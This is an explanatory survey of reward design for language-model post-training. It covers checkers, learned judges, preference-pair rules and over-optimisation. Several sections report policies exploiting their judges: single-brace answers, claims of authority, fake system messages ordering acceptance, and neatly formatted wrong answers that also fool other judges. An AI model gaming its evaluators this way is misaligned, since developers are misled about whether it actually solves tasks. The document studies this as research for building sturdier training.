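According to Yan and colleagues, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for its reasoning model R1 to prevent reward hacking. ByteDance used learned evaluators for Seed1.5-Thinking to get more precise and robust signals. A model could exploit a learned evaluator's weaknesses over a long training run, but a learned evaluator can also recognise right answers in forms that rules miss. Experiments on checkers and judges support both concerns, so the companies' choices don't settle which approach is better in general.

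A developer can also choose the type of reward by task. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, the company used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt.

### A checker first, then a judge

Huang and colleagues used both kinds of evaluator on the same answers. The checker goes first, and any answer it accepts gets the reward at once. The judge sees only the rejected answers and can overturn the rejection. If $R_c$ is the checker's recall and $R_j$ is the judge's recall on the right answers that the checker rejected, the recall of the hybrid is

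$$R = R_c + (1-R_c)\,R_j.$$

On answers from a strong model, the Math-Verify checker had an average recall of 93%. The judge, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 49% of the right answers that Math-Verify missed. Their combined recall should therefore be about 96.4% (93% plus 49% of the remaining 7%), which is consistent with the gain of about 3 points that Huang and colleagues measured.

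Of the answers that the checker rejected and the judge accepted, only 68% were right. If 17 of 100 rejected answers are right, roughly the proportion in the data, the judge accepts about 8 of those and about 4 wrong ones. The hybrid's precision still stayed above 98% because the checker had already accepted most of the right answers. Precision would be lower on prompts where the policy usually fails, because a larger share of the accepted answers would come from the judge.

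Training with the hybrid reached an average accuracy of 58.3 across six benchmarks, against 55.1 with the checker alone, based on the best checkpoint of each run. About two thirds of that gain comes from two small competition sets. On AMC 2023, the hybrid scored 70.0 against 62.5, a difference of three problems out of 40. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, it scored 20.4 against 15.3, measured over repeated attempts.

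On another benchmark, Minerva Math, the hybrid run was 3.7 points ahead with rule-based grading but 3.3 points behind with GPT-4o as the grader. The hybrid run had the higher average under both graders, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The method adds one judge call for every rejected answer, which Huang and colleagues describe as an acceptable overhead. In a round of 8,192 answers, a checker that accepts 60% leaves about 3,300 for the judge. A checker that accepts only 10% leaves about 7,400, so the method saves the fewest judge calls on the hardest prompts.

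The hybrid also can't correct the checker when it accepts a wrong answer, because the judge sees only the answers the checker rejects. Each rejected answer gives the policy a chance to fool the judge, which is how one of the researchers' runs, with a fine-tuned judge, collapsed.

### Adding rules or checks to a reward model

On open-ended tasks, where no checker can go first, developers often add scores together. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, add written rules to a reward model trained on preferences. They gave DeepSeek-R1 256 preference pairs and had it reason about why one answer was better. They then prompted it to extract rules from that reasoning and merge the duplicates, which typically left 1–2% of the original list. During training, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters marks each rule as met or not met. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model,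 the training score is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} + 10\,m - 7.5,$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $m$ is the share of rules that the answer meets. An answer that meets every rule gains 2.5 points, and one that meets half of them loses 2.5. Under GRPO the constant 7.5 makes no difference, but the factor of 10 sets how much the rules count against the reward model.

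A Llama-3-8B policy trained this way won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length. The best policy trained on the reward model alone won 16.8%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the two policies scored 7.85 and 7.68 out of ten, respectively.

The rules may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and Xiong instructed the judge to mark a rule as met only if the answer was also concise, which could by itself raise a length-adjusted win rate. The judge was also fairly noisy. When they repeated its verdicts 100 times, the more common verdict appeared about 84% of the time on average, compared with about half for a coin toss. Averaging over many rules reduces this noise.

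*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model's score with checks of correctness. In its system, called RewardAgent, a language model reads the request and selects the checks that apply. To check facts, RewardAgent lists the claims on which two answers differ and examines only those, which takes far fewer searches than checking every claim. For constraints such as a maximum length, it writes a short Python program and runs it on the answer. It then adds the results to the score from the reward model, ArmoRM, with equal weights.

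ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5% on three benchmarks that test whether an evaluator picks the better of two answers. RewardAgent, with GPT-4o mini running the checks, reached 72.5%. GPT-4o mini scored only 45.9% as an ordinary judge, so the gain came from giving it narrower tasks. Removing the factual check lowered accuracy on one chat benchmark from 73.1% to 54.0%, and removing the constraint programs lowered accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark from 75.5% to 60.4%. Giving RewardAgent access to a search engine lowered its average to 70.3%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant text.

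These figures measure static accuracy. Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to build DPO pairs, and report that on several benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on those pairs beat one trained on ArmoRM's pairs.

### Ranking answers within a checker's verdict

In a plain sum, a high reward-model score can outweigh a wrong answer. Tao and colleagues prevent this with a method called HERO. The checker first divides a group into accepted and rejected answers. The reward model then ranks the answers within each set, and HERO rescales its scores to a narrow band:

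$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts it}\end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{r-\min r}{\max r-\min r}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the minimum and maximum are taken over the answer's own set. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a persuasive wrong answer that the checker rejects can't outscore an accepted one. But a right answer that the checker rejects stays in the lower band too, whereas a judge reviewing the rejections could accept it.

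Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 maths problems at a time. The columns show the training signal:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Checker | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

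HERO did best in every row, but its lead was much smaller when the training problems were hard to check, because the checker then rejected most answers. On a weaker 8-billion-parameter model trained on the easy-to-check problems, HERO beat the better single signal by about 2 points on both kinds of test.

Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected answers. On the easily checked benchmarks, accuracy was 59.4 with no ranking, 60.3 when only accepted answers were ranked, 61.4 when only rejected answers were ranked, and 62.0 when both were. When a checker rejects a whole group, ordinary GRPO has no training signal, but HERO still ranks the answers.

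When a group's answers are all accepted or all rejected, the reward model alone determines their order, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even tiny score differences. Restricting the reward model's scores to narrow bands therefore limits its influence only when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects HERO's prompt weighting. HERO multiplies all of a prompt's scores by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report 62.0 with this weighting and 60.8 without it. But a weight shared by the whole group cancels in the division, so the weighting can only work in an implementation that skips that step.

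### From scores to preference pairs

The usual way to build a DPO pair is to take the highest-scoring answer in a group as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with scores from a judge that marks each answer against a rubric. Yes-or-no marks often produce ties, since four equally weighted criteria allow only five different scores, so the paper replaces each mark with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false".

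Suppose two answers each meet three of four criteria. The first answer's differences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.9, which average 0.43. The second's are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, which average 0.25. Using the averages breaks the tie in favour of the first answer, which the judge was surer about.

If a pair is built from the highest- and lowest-scored answers in a group, the top answer may be the one the evaluator overrates most rather than the best one. A minimum margin between the two scores removes pairs that differ only by noise, but not pairs in which the evaluator is badly wrong, because a large error also creates a large margin.

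*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter rule for scoring summaries of hospital stays. A fine-tuned model compares each claim in a summary with the patient's records and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed. Single labels were unreliable. Even when the model flagged a contradiction by a wide margin, it was right only about 29% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on totals. A summary gets 1 point for each supported claim, loses 3 for each contradicted claim and 0.5 for each claim not addressed, and gets a further 0.25 per claim for up to 12 claims. It also loses points for repetition and stock phrases.

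Two summaries form a pair only if their scores differ by at least 2 and their numbers of claims differ by no more than 6. The chosen summary may have at most two claims labelled contradicted, with at most one of them contradicted by a wide margin. The rejected summary must have at least one claim labelled contradicted by a wide margin.

Consider three invented summaries of one hospital stay:

| Summary | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed | Score |
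|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 1 | 13.5 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |

A and B make a valid pair if at least one of B's contradictions has a wide margin. C also scores well above B, but it contains ten fewer claims. Training the policy to prefer C over B would teach it to avoid errors by saying less, so the rule excludes that pair.

The researchers sampled eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts and obtained 1,513 preference pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o, which was not used to build the pairs, labelled 11.6% of the original model's claims as contradicted and 6.4% of the trained policy's. Two researchers in the field compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them. For factual accuracy, they preferred the trained policy in 56 of 100 assessments and the original in 18. The improvement was much smaller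 on 1,000 patients from a later dataset, where the share of claims GPT-4o labelled as contradicted fell from 11.2% to 10.2%.

Liu and colleagues also trained three policies on each of several simpler rules. GPT-4o supplied the claim counts in this table, and the last column is a measure of repeated text:

| Rule for building pairs | Claims contradicted | Supported claims per summary | Repetition |
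|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.02 |
| No limits on contradicted claims | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.01 |
| No claim matching, length credit or repetition penalty | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.09 |
| Random pairs | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.08 |

By this measure, the limits on contradicted claims added nothing, while matching the amount of content and penalising repetition helped. The model that had built the pairs showed a much smaller difference, with contradicted-claim rates of 1.3% for the full rule and 1.6% without the matching and penalties.

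A developer can also build pairs around the step where two attempts diverge. If both answers begin with the same text, the log-probability of that text cancels in the DPO loss, so only the text after the split affects training. In the prime-sum problem, the shared text could explain what a prime is, with one continuation starting its list at 2 and the other at 1. An outcome score alone doesn't identify the faulty step, so the developer samples several endings from each branch and compares how often they succeed. This takes more samples per pair, but training no longer penalises correct early lines because of a later mistake.

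### Why a sum can build poor pairs

When an answer must meet several requirements, the way a developer combines the scores determines what the model learns from the pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026), the task was to design simplified engines that were feasible and met a mass requirement. A learned evaluator scored each design separately for feasibility and for mass. The researchers built 4,000 pairs by adding the two scores and another 4,000 with a hard gate, which first requires a design to pass on feasibility and then ranks by mass. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. The success rate per sampled design was 0.134 with the sum and 0.311 with the gate.

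An invented group of three designs shows what goes wrong:

| Design | Feasibility score | Mass score | Meets both requirements | Sum | Rank under the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 | Yes | 4.9 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 0.2 | No, wrong mass | 9.2 | 2 |
| C | −6 | 0.5 | No, not feasible | −5.5 | 3 |

The sum picks B over C. B is a failure, but its very high feasibility score outweighs its wrong mass. Training on this pair teaches the policy to make designs feasible, but also to favour the worse mass score. The gate picks A over C, and A is better on both feasibility and mass. Under the gate, once a design is feasible, extra feasibility points can't compensate for the wrong mass.

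Cieślak and Łubiński measured what their real pairs contrasted. In this table, each gap is the average advantage of the chosen design over the rejected one according to an exact calculation:

| Rule for ranking designs | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Success per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.134 |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.311 |
| Sum with feasibility weighted 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.312 |
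| Sum with feasibility weighted 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.258 |

The policy learned little about mass from the equal-weight sum. A weight of 0.1 restored the balance and matched the gate, although the two methods shared only 15% of their pairs. A sum can therefore work, but only with the right weight, which is hard to find. The researchers had picked 0.005 because it was best at selecting one good design from a group, but the pairs it produced had too little contrast in feasibility. On another task, designing programs that process heart signals, a method for setting the weight without using the gate failed to match the gate in any of three model families.

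A gate loses its advantage over a sum when one requirement no longer separates the answers. On school maths problems, where an answer had to be correct and in the right format, the success rate was 0.647 with the sum and 0.642 with the gate. The answers' format scores had become almost identical, so both rules effectively ranked the answers by correctness.

Online training can run into the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a sum of correctness and points for good behaviour, such as citing evidence and avoiding needless searches. As the training score climbed, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then changed the reward to

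$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B,$$

where $F$ measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $B$ is the total for behaviour. A wrong answer with $F=0$ and $B=0.6$ would score 0.6 under the sum and 0 under this gate. A half-right answer with no behaviour points scores 0.5 under both, so the gate reverses their order.

Verma reports that the gaming stopped, but this is one practitioner's account of a few runs. Verma prefers a smooth gate to an all-or-nothing one because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. A more likely benefit is that partly right answers still earn some credit for good behaviour. Verma also warns that a gate fails when almost every answer is wrong, because the behaviour points then almost never count. In that case, the policy first needs supervised training, easier problems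 or partial credit.

### Comparing against random rewards

A policy can improve during training even when its rewards carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards generally did not help Llama and OLMo models. The researchers concluded that training had drawn out habits the Qwen model already had, such as reasoning in computer code.

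*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) later pointed to a further cause, presenting evidence that Qwen2.5 models had seen many MATH-500 problems before this training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

Huang and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5 model, so some of its improvement with the checker alone might also have occurred with random rewards. The further 3.2 points from the hybrid evaluator are less doubtful, since both runs started from the same model and used the same problems. A developer can measure the effect directly by adding a run with the same model, prompts and number of steps but random scores.

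For DPO, the equivalent control is to pair answers at random, as Liu and colleagues did. Their random pairs lowered GPT-4o's rate of contradicted claims from 11.6% to 10.2%, about a third of the full rule's improvement. The three random runs varied by about a point, so much of that drop could be chance. Still, without these runs, readers would have credited the evaluator with the whole improvement.

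## How training exploits a judge's mistakes

Most published error rates for evaluators come from answers that models wrote before training began. Training then changes the answers, so a mistake that few answers trigger at the start can affect most of the evaluator's verdicts by the end.

### Why quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a method that later studies copied. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

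They optimised either with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, or with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over answers from the new policy, of how much their log-probability has risen since the start. For best-of-n sampling there is a simple formula:

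$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance, the gold score $R$ followed two slightly different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. The fitted values depend on both the method and the reward model. The invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ illustrate the shape for best-of-n. The gold score is in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, relative to the starting policy's average.

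| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at a distance of $a/2b$, which here corresponds to choosing from 148 answers per prompt. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing from four. The small reward model's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to the distance, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000.

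Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they tolerated more optimisation. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. A KL divergence penalty during reinforcement learning acted like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so knowing a safe KL value for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

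Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because random noise in the reward model can't explain it. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Picking high scorers then selects for quality and luck equally, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better. Quality rises half as much as the score, and more optimisation never lowers it. Unfamiliar answers can cause a fall. For example, optimising against a reward model that favours length can push answers past the point where extra length helps.

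These curves come from GPT-3 models. The gold score is itself a model's output, so the curves don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

The safe distance also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

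$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. A policy that stays within $K$ of a starting policy that ignores quality can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The labels, for their part, carry information only about the answers that appear in them, of which there are at most $2M$, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the amount of data, the labels can't support any further gain.

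In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that model's data barely distinguish the two. Under either law, adding data raises the peak only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments selected and reweighted sampled answers, and the result has not yet been tested by training a policy.

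### DPO over-optimises too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar hump with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each loss they tried seven values of $\beta$, the constant that holds the policy near the reference model. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

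As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, most of the largest models peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse, before training repeated any pair. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

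Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had a discernible relationship with its win rate. The researchers attribute this to an objective that constrains the policy too little. The DPO loss allows both answers in a pair to become less probable. Their lost probability must then go to other answers, which may include bad ones that no labeller compared.

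### Judges that test better and train worse

Training against a more accurate evaluator often produces a better policy, as expected if over-optimisation comes from the evaluator's errors. But an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably predict how good the policy will be.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of judge for creative writing. One kind, trained with GRPO, reasons in text before it picks the better of two stories. The other, trained by supervised fine-tuning, gives only the letter of the better story. They trained both kinds on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which was itself trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes.

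At all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used the judges for online DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs at every step. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average gap was 126 points of Elo, a rating computed from pairwise wins. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated policy would win about two comparisons in three with that gap.

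The same reversal appeared between two checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, where the earlier one, with 79.2% static accuracy, trained a better policy than the later one, with 82.3%. A judge's size was a more reliable predictor of policy quality than its static accuracy. The answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters produced the best results for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

The claim that the answer-only judges trained better writers is less certain. The gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories. A much larger judge with different instructions preferred the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one of the settings where the answer-only judge did better, 94% of its policy's stories began with the same line. This suggests that the policy was learning what the gold judge scored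 highly as much as how to write.

A run by Huang and colleagues has a more reliable gold label because the task was mathematics with reference answers. In their hybrid evaluator, a judge re-evaluates answers that the checker rejects. They fine-tuned a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to give more concise and focused verdicts. On the rejected answers, the judge's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

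The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each version of the judge. At every saved checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded the policy's answers to 1,000 of the training questions. In both runs, the training score stayed close to GPT-4o's score for about 450 rounds. Then, in the run with the fine-tuned judge, the training score jumped but GPT-4o's did not. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell, and the run eventually collapsed. The run with the less accurate base judge stayed stable.

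The policy had stopped solving problems. Many of its answers were a single character, such as an opening brace, and others were long strings of meaningless text. The checker correctly rejected these answers, but the judge then overturned the rejections.

The usual practice of reporting a run's best checkpoint would have hidden the failure. The collapsed run's best checkpoint averaged 58.1 across six benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for the stable run, because the policy had learned a good deal before it began exploiting the flaw.

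### Which flaw a policy finds first

The base judge had weaknesses similar to those of the fine-tuned judge. When Huang and colleagues gave both judges answers made only of symbols, the base judge accepted 24% of them and the fine-tuned judge accepted 30%. This difference is too small to explain why one training run collapsed and the other did not.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a judge's error rate is only half of the explanation. GRPO can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded instances to expect in one training step:

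$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. A developer can measure both rates before training.

With 256 answers per step, a policy that produces some pattern 2.13% of the time will write it about 5.5 times. If the judge accepts it 61% of the time, about 3.3 of those instances earn a reward. The table compares the two main patterns in each of two runs against the same judge:

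| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims authority and declares the answer correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 1 | Says that theorems prove the answer, without applying any | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Says that theorems prove the answer, without applying any | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
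| 2 | Imitates a system message that orders acceptance | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In the first run, the policy exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often, and in the second, it exploited the one that the policy itself had produced less often. Exposure correctly identified the exploited pattern in both runs.

Lyu and colleagues' main experiment used 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 known patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row, which happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, the highest false positive rate in 6, and the highest starting frequency in 2. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, with each doubling roughly halving the number of steps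 beforehand.

The false positive rate by itself is still useful for predicting whether a pattern will be exploited at all. In the 24 runs that the researchers used to test this, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure mainly helps to decide which of several flaws matters most.

All 12 affected runs used hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. One reason exploitation occurred only on hard problems is that GRPO gives a successful answer a larger advantage when few answers in its group succeed. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. A pattern must also do better than the average answer to become more common. A pattern that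 the judge accepts 61% of the time easily beats the average on hard problems but not on easy ones, where honest attempts do slightly better. The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment is artificial in that the researchers seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. They did this because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern with an exposure under 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Without seeding, no exploitation occurred. In six further runs with only two seeded patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, exposure again correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first every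 time.

The policy that Huang and colleagues trained needed no seeding, possibly in part because their rounds had 8,192 answers. At the natural rate that Lyu and colleagues measured, a round that size would contain about one answer from the 14 patterns, while the smaller experiment would produce one every 36 steps. The comparison is rough because the two policies differ, but it suggests that large runs can reveal flaws that a small pilot misses.

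Lyu and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned judge from the collapsed run accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, while the base judge from the stable run accepted it on 13%. This gap is much wider than the one in the averages over many symbols. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three random seeds and the base judge with one. The original run with the base judge may therefore have been stable partly by luck.

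Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, another pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the average score rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still earn a positive advantage. When the researchers added a rule to reject the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the policy adopted another one, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

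### Wrong answers that look right

When a judge has no reference answer, the main risk is wrong answers that look ordinary. They are much harder to spot in a sample of outputs than an obvious failure such as a lone brace.

Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and judged them without reference answers. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected. As in Zhou's test of the untrained model, the answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. A hidden check against the correct answers did not influence training.

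On 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% after, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than those it accepted before. When Zhou built the pairs from correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, so DPO itself did not cause the inflation.

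The answers also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| The 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

This transfer matters because many developers check a policy with a second judge. The policy moved towards answers that language models in general tend to accept, not just answers that exploit the quirks of its own judge, so the other judges missed errors too. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three families newly accepted, 117 were to questions where none of the three had accepted the original answer.

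The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $A$ is its true accuracy, the judge overstates it by

$$\text{pass rate} - A = (1-A)\times\text{FPR} - A\times(1-\text{recall}).$$

Before training, the policy's accuracy $A$ was 0.209, and the judge's false positive rate was 0.651 and its recall 0.964, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training widened the gap to 0.74. The gap can't exceed $1-A$, because a policy that is usually right has few wrong answers for the judge to accept. When Zhou let the models reason normally, their accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The 0.74 gap therefore comes from a deliberately weakened policy. It is most relevant to problems that a policy can't yet solve, which are also the problems where training can help most.

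The outcome also varied with the random seed. In a repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with three seeds and did not rise with the other two.

Selection alone can produce the same effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge which one was best. The judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true pass rate for a single program and 59 points above it for the program chosen from the 16. Choosing from 16 programs took 16 times the computation but raised the share that passed their unit tests only from 27% to 29%.

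### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

These failures might occur because the judge is weak in absolute terms, or because it isn't strong enough relative to the policy it scores. If only relative strength matters, developers need a stronger judge every time the policy improves.

Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using GRPO and judges that saw no reference answers. The study covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs each. Before training, Wang measured each judge's skill as the chance that it would score a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

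The results for the smaller policy include these:

| Judge | Skill before training | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
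| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |

By the end of training, every judge accepted far more wrong answers than at the start, though more skilled judges were generally fooled less. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's skill and how deeply the policy fooled it was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families, as the last three rows show.

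Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance directly test whether a judge's lead over the policy determines how long the policy takes to fool it. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. Yet by Wang's main threshold, the small policy fooled its judge after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy. The other comparison also suggests that the lead is not decisive.

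Even so, the data could not show that skill predicts either the depth or the speed of the gaming better than the lead does. Wang calculated the lead from the judge's skill and the policy's accuracy, so the two measures rank the judges identically for any one policy, and the study included only two policies. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policy, and the one exception came from another model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore did not test a judge clearly weaker than the policy it scores, which is the case that worries many researchers.

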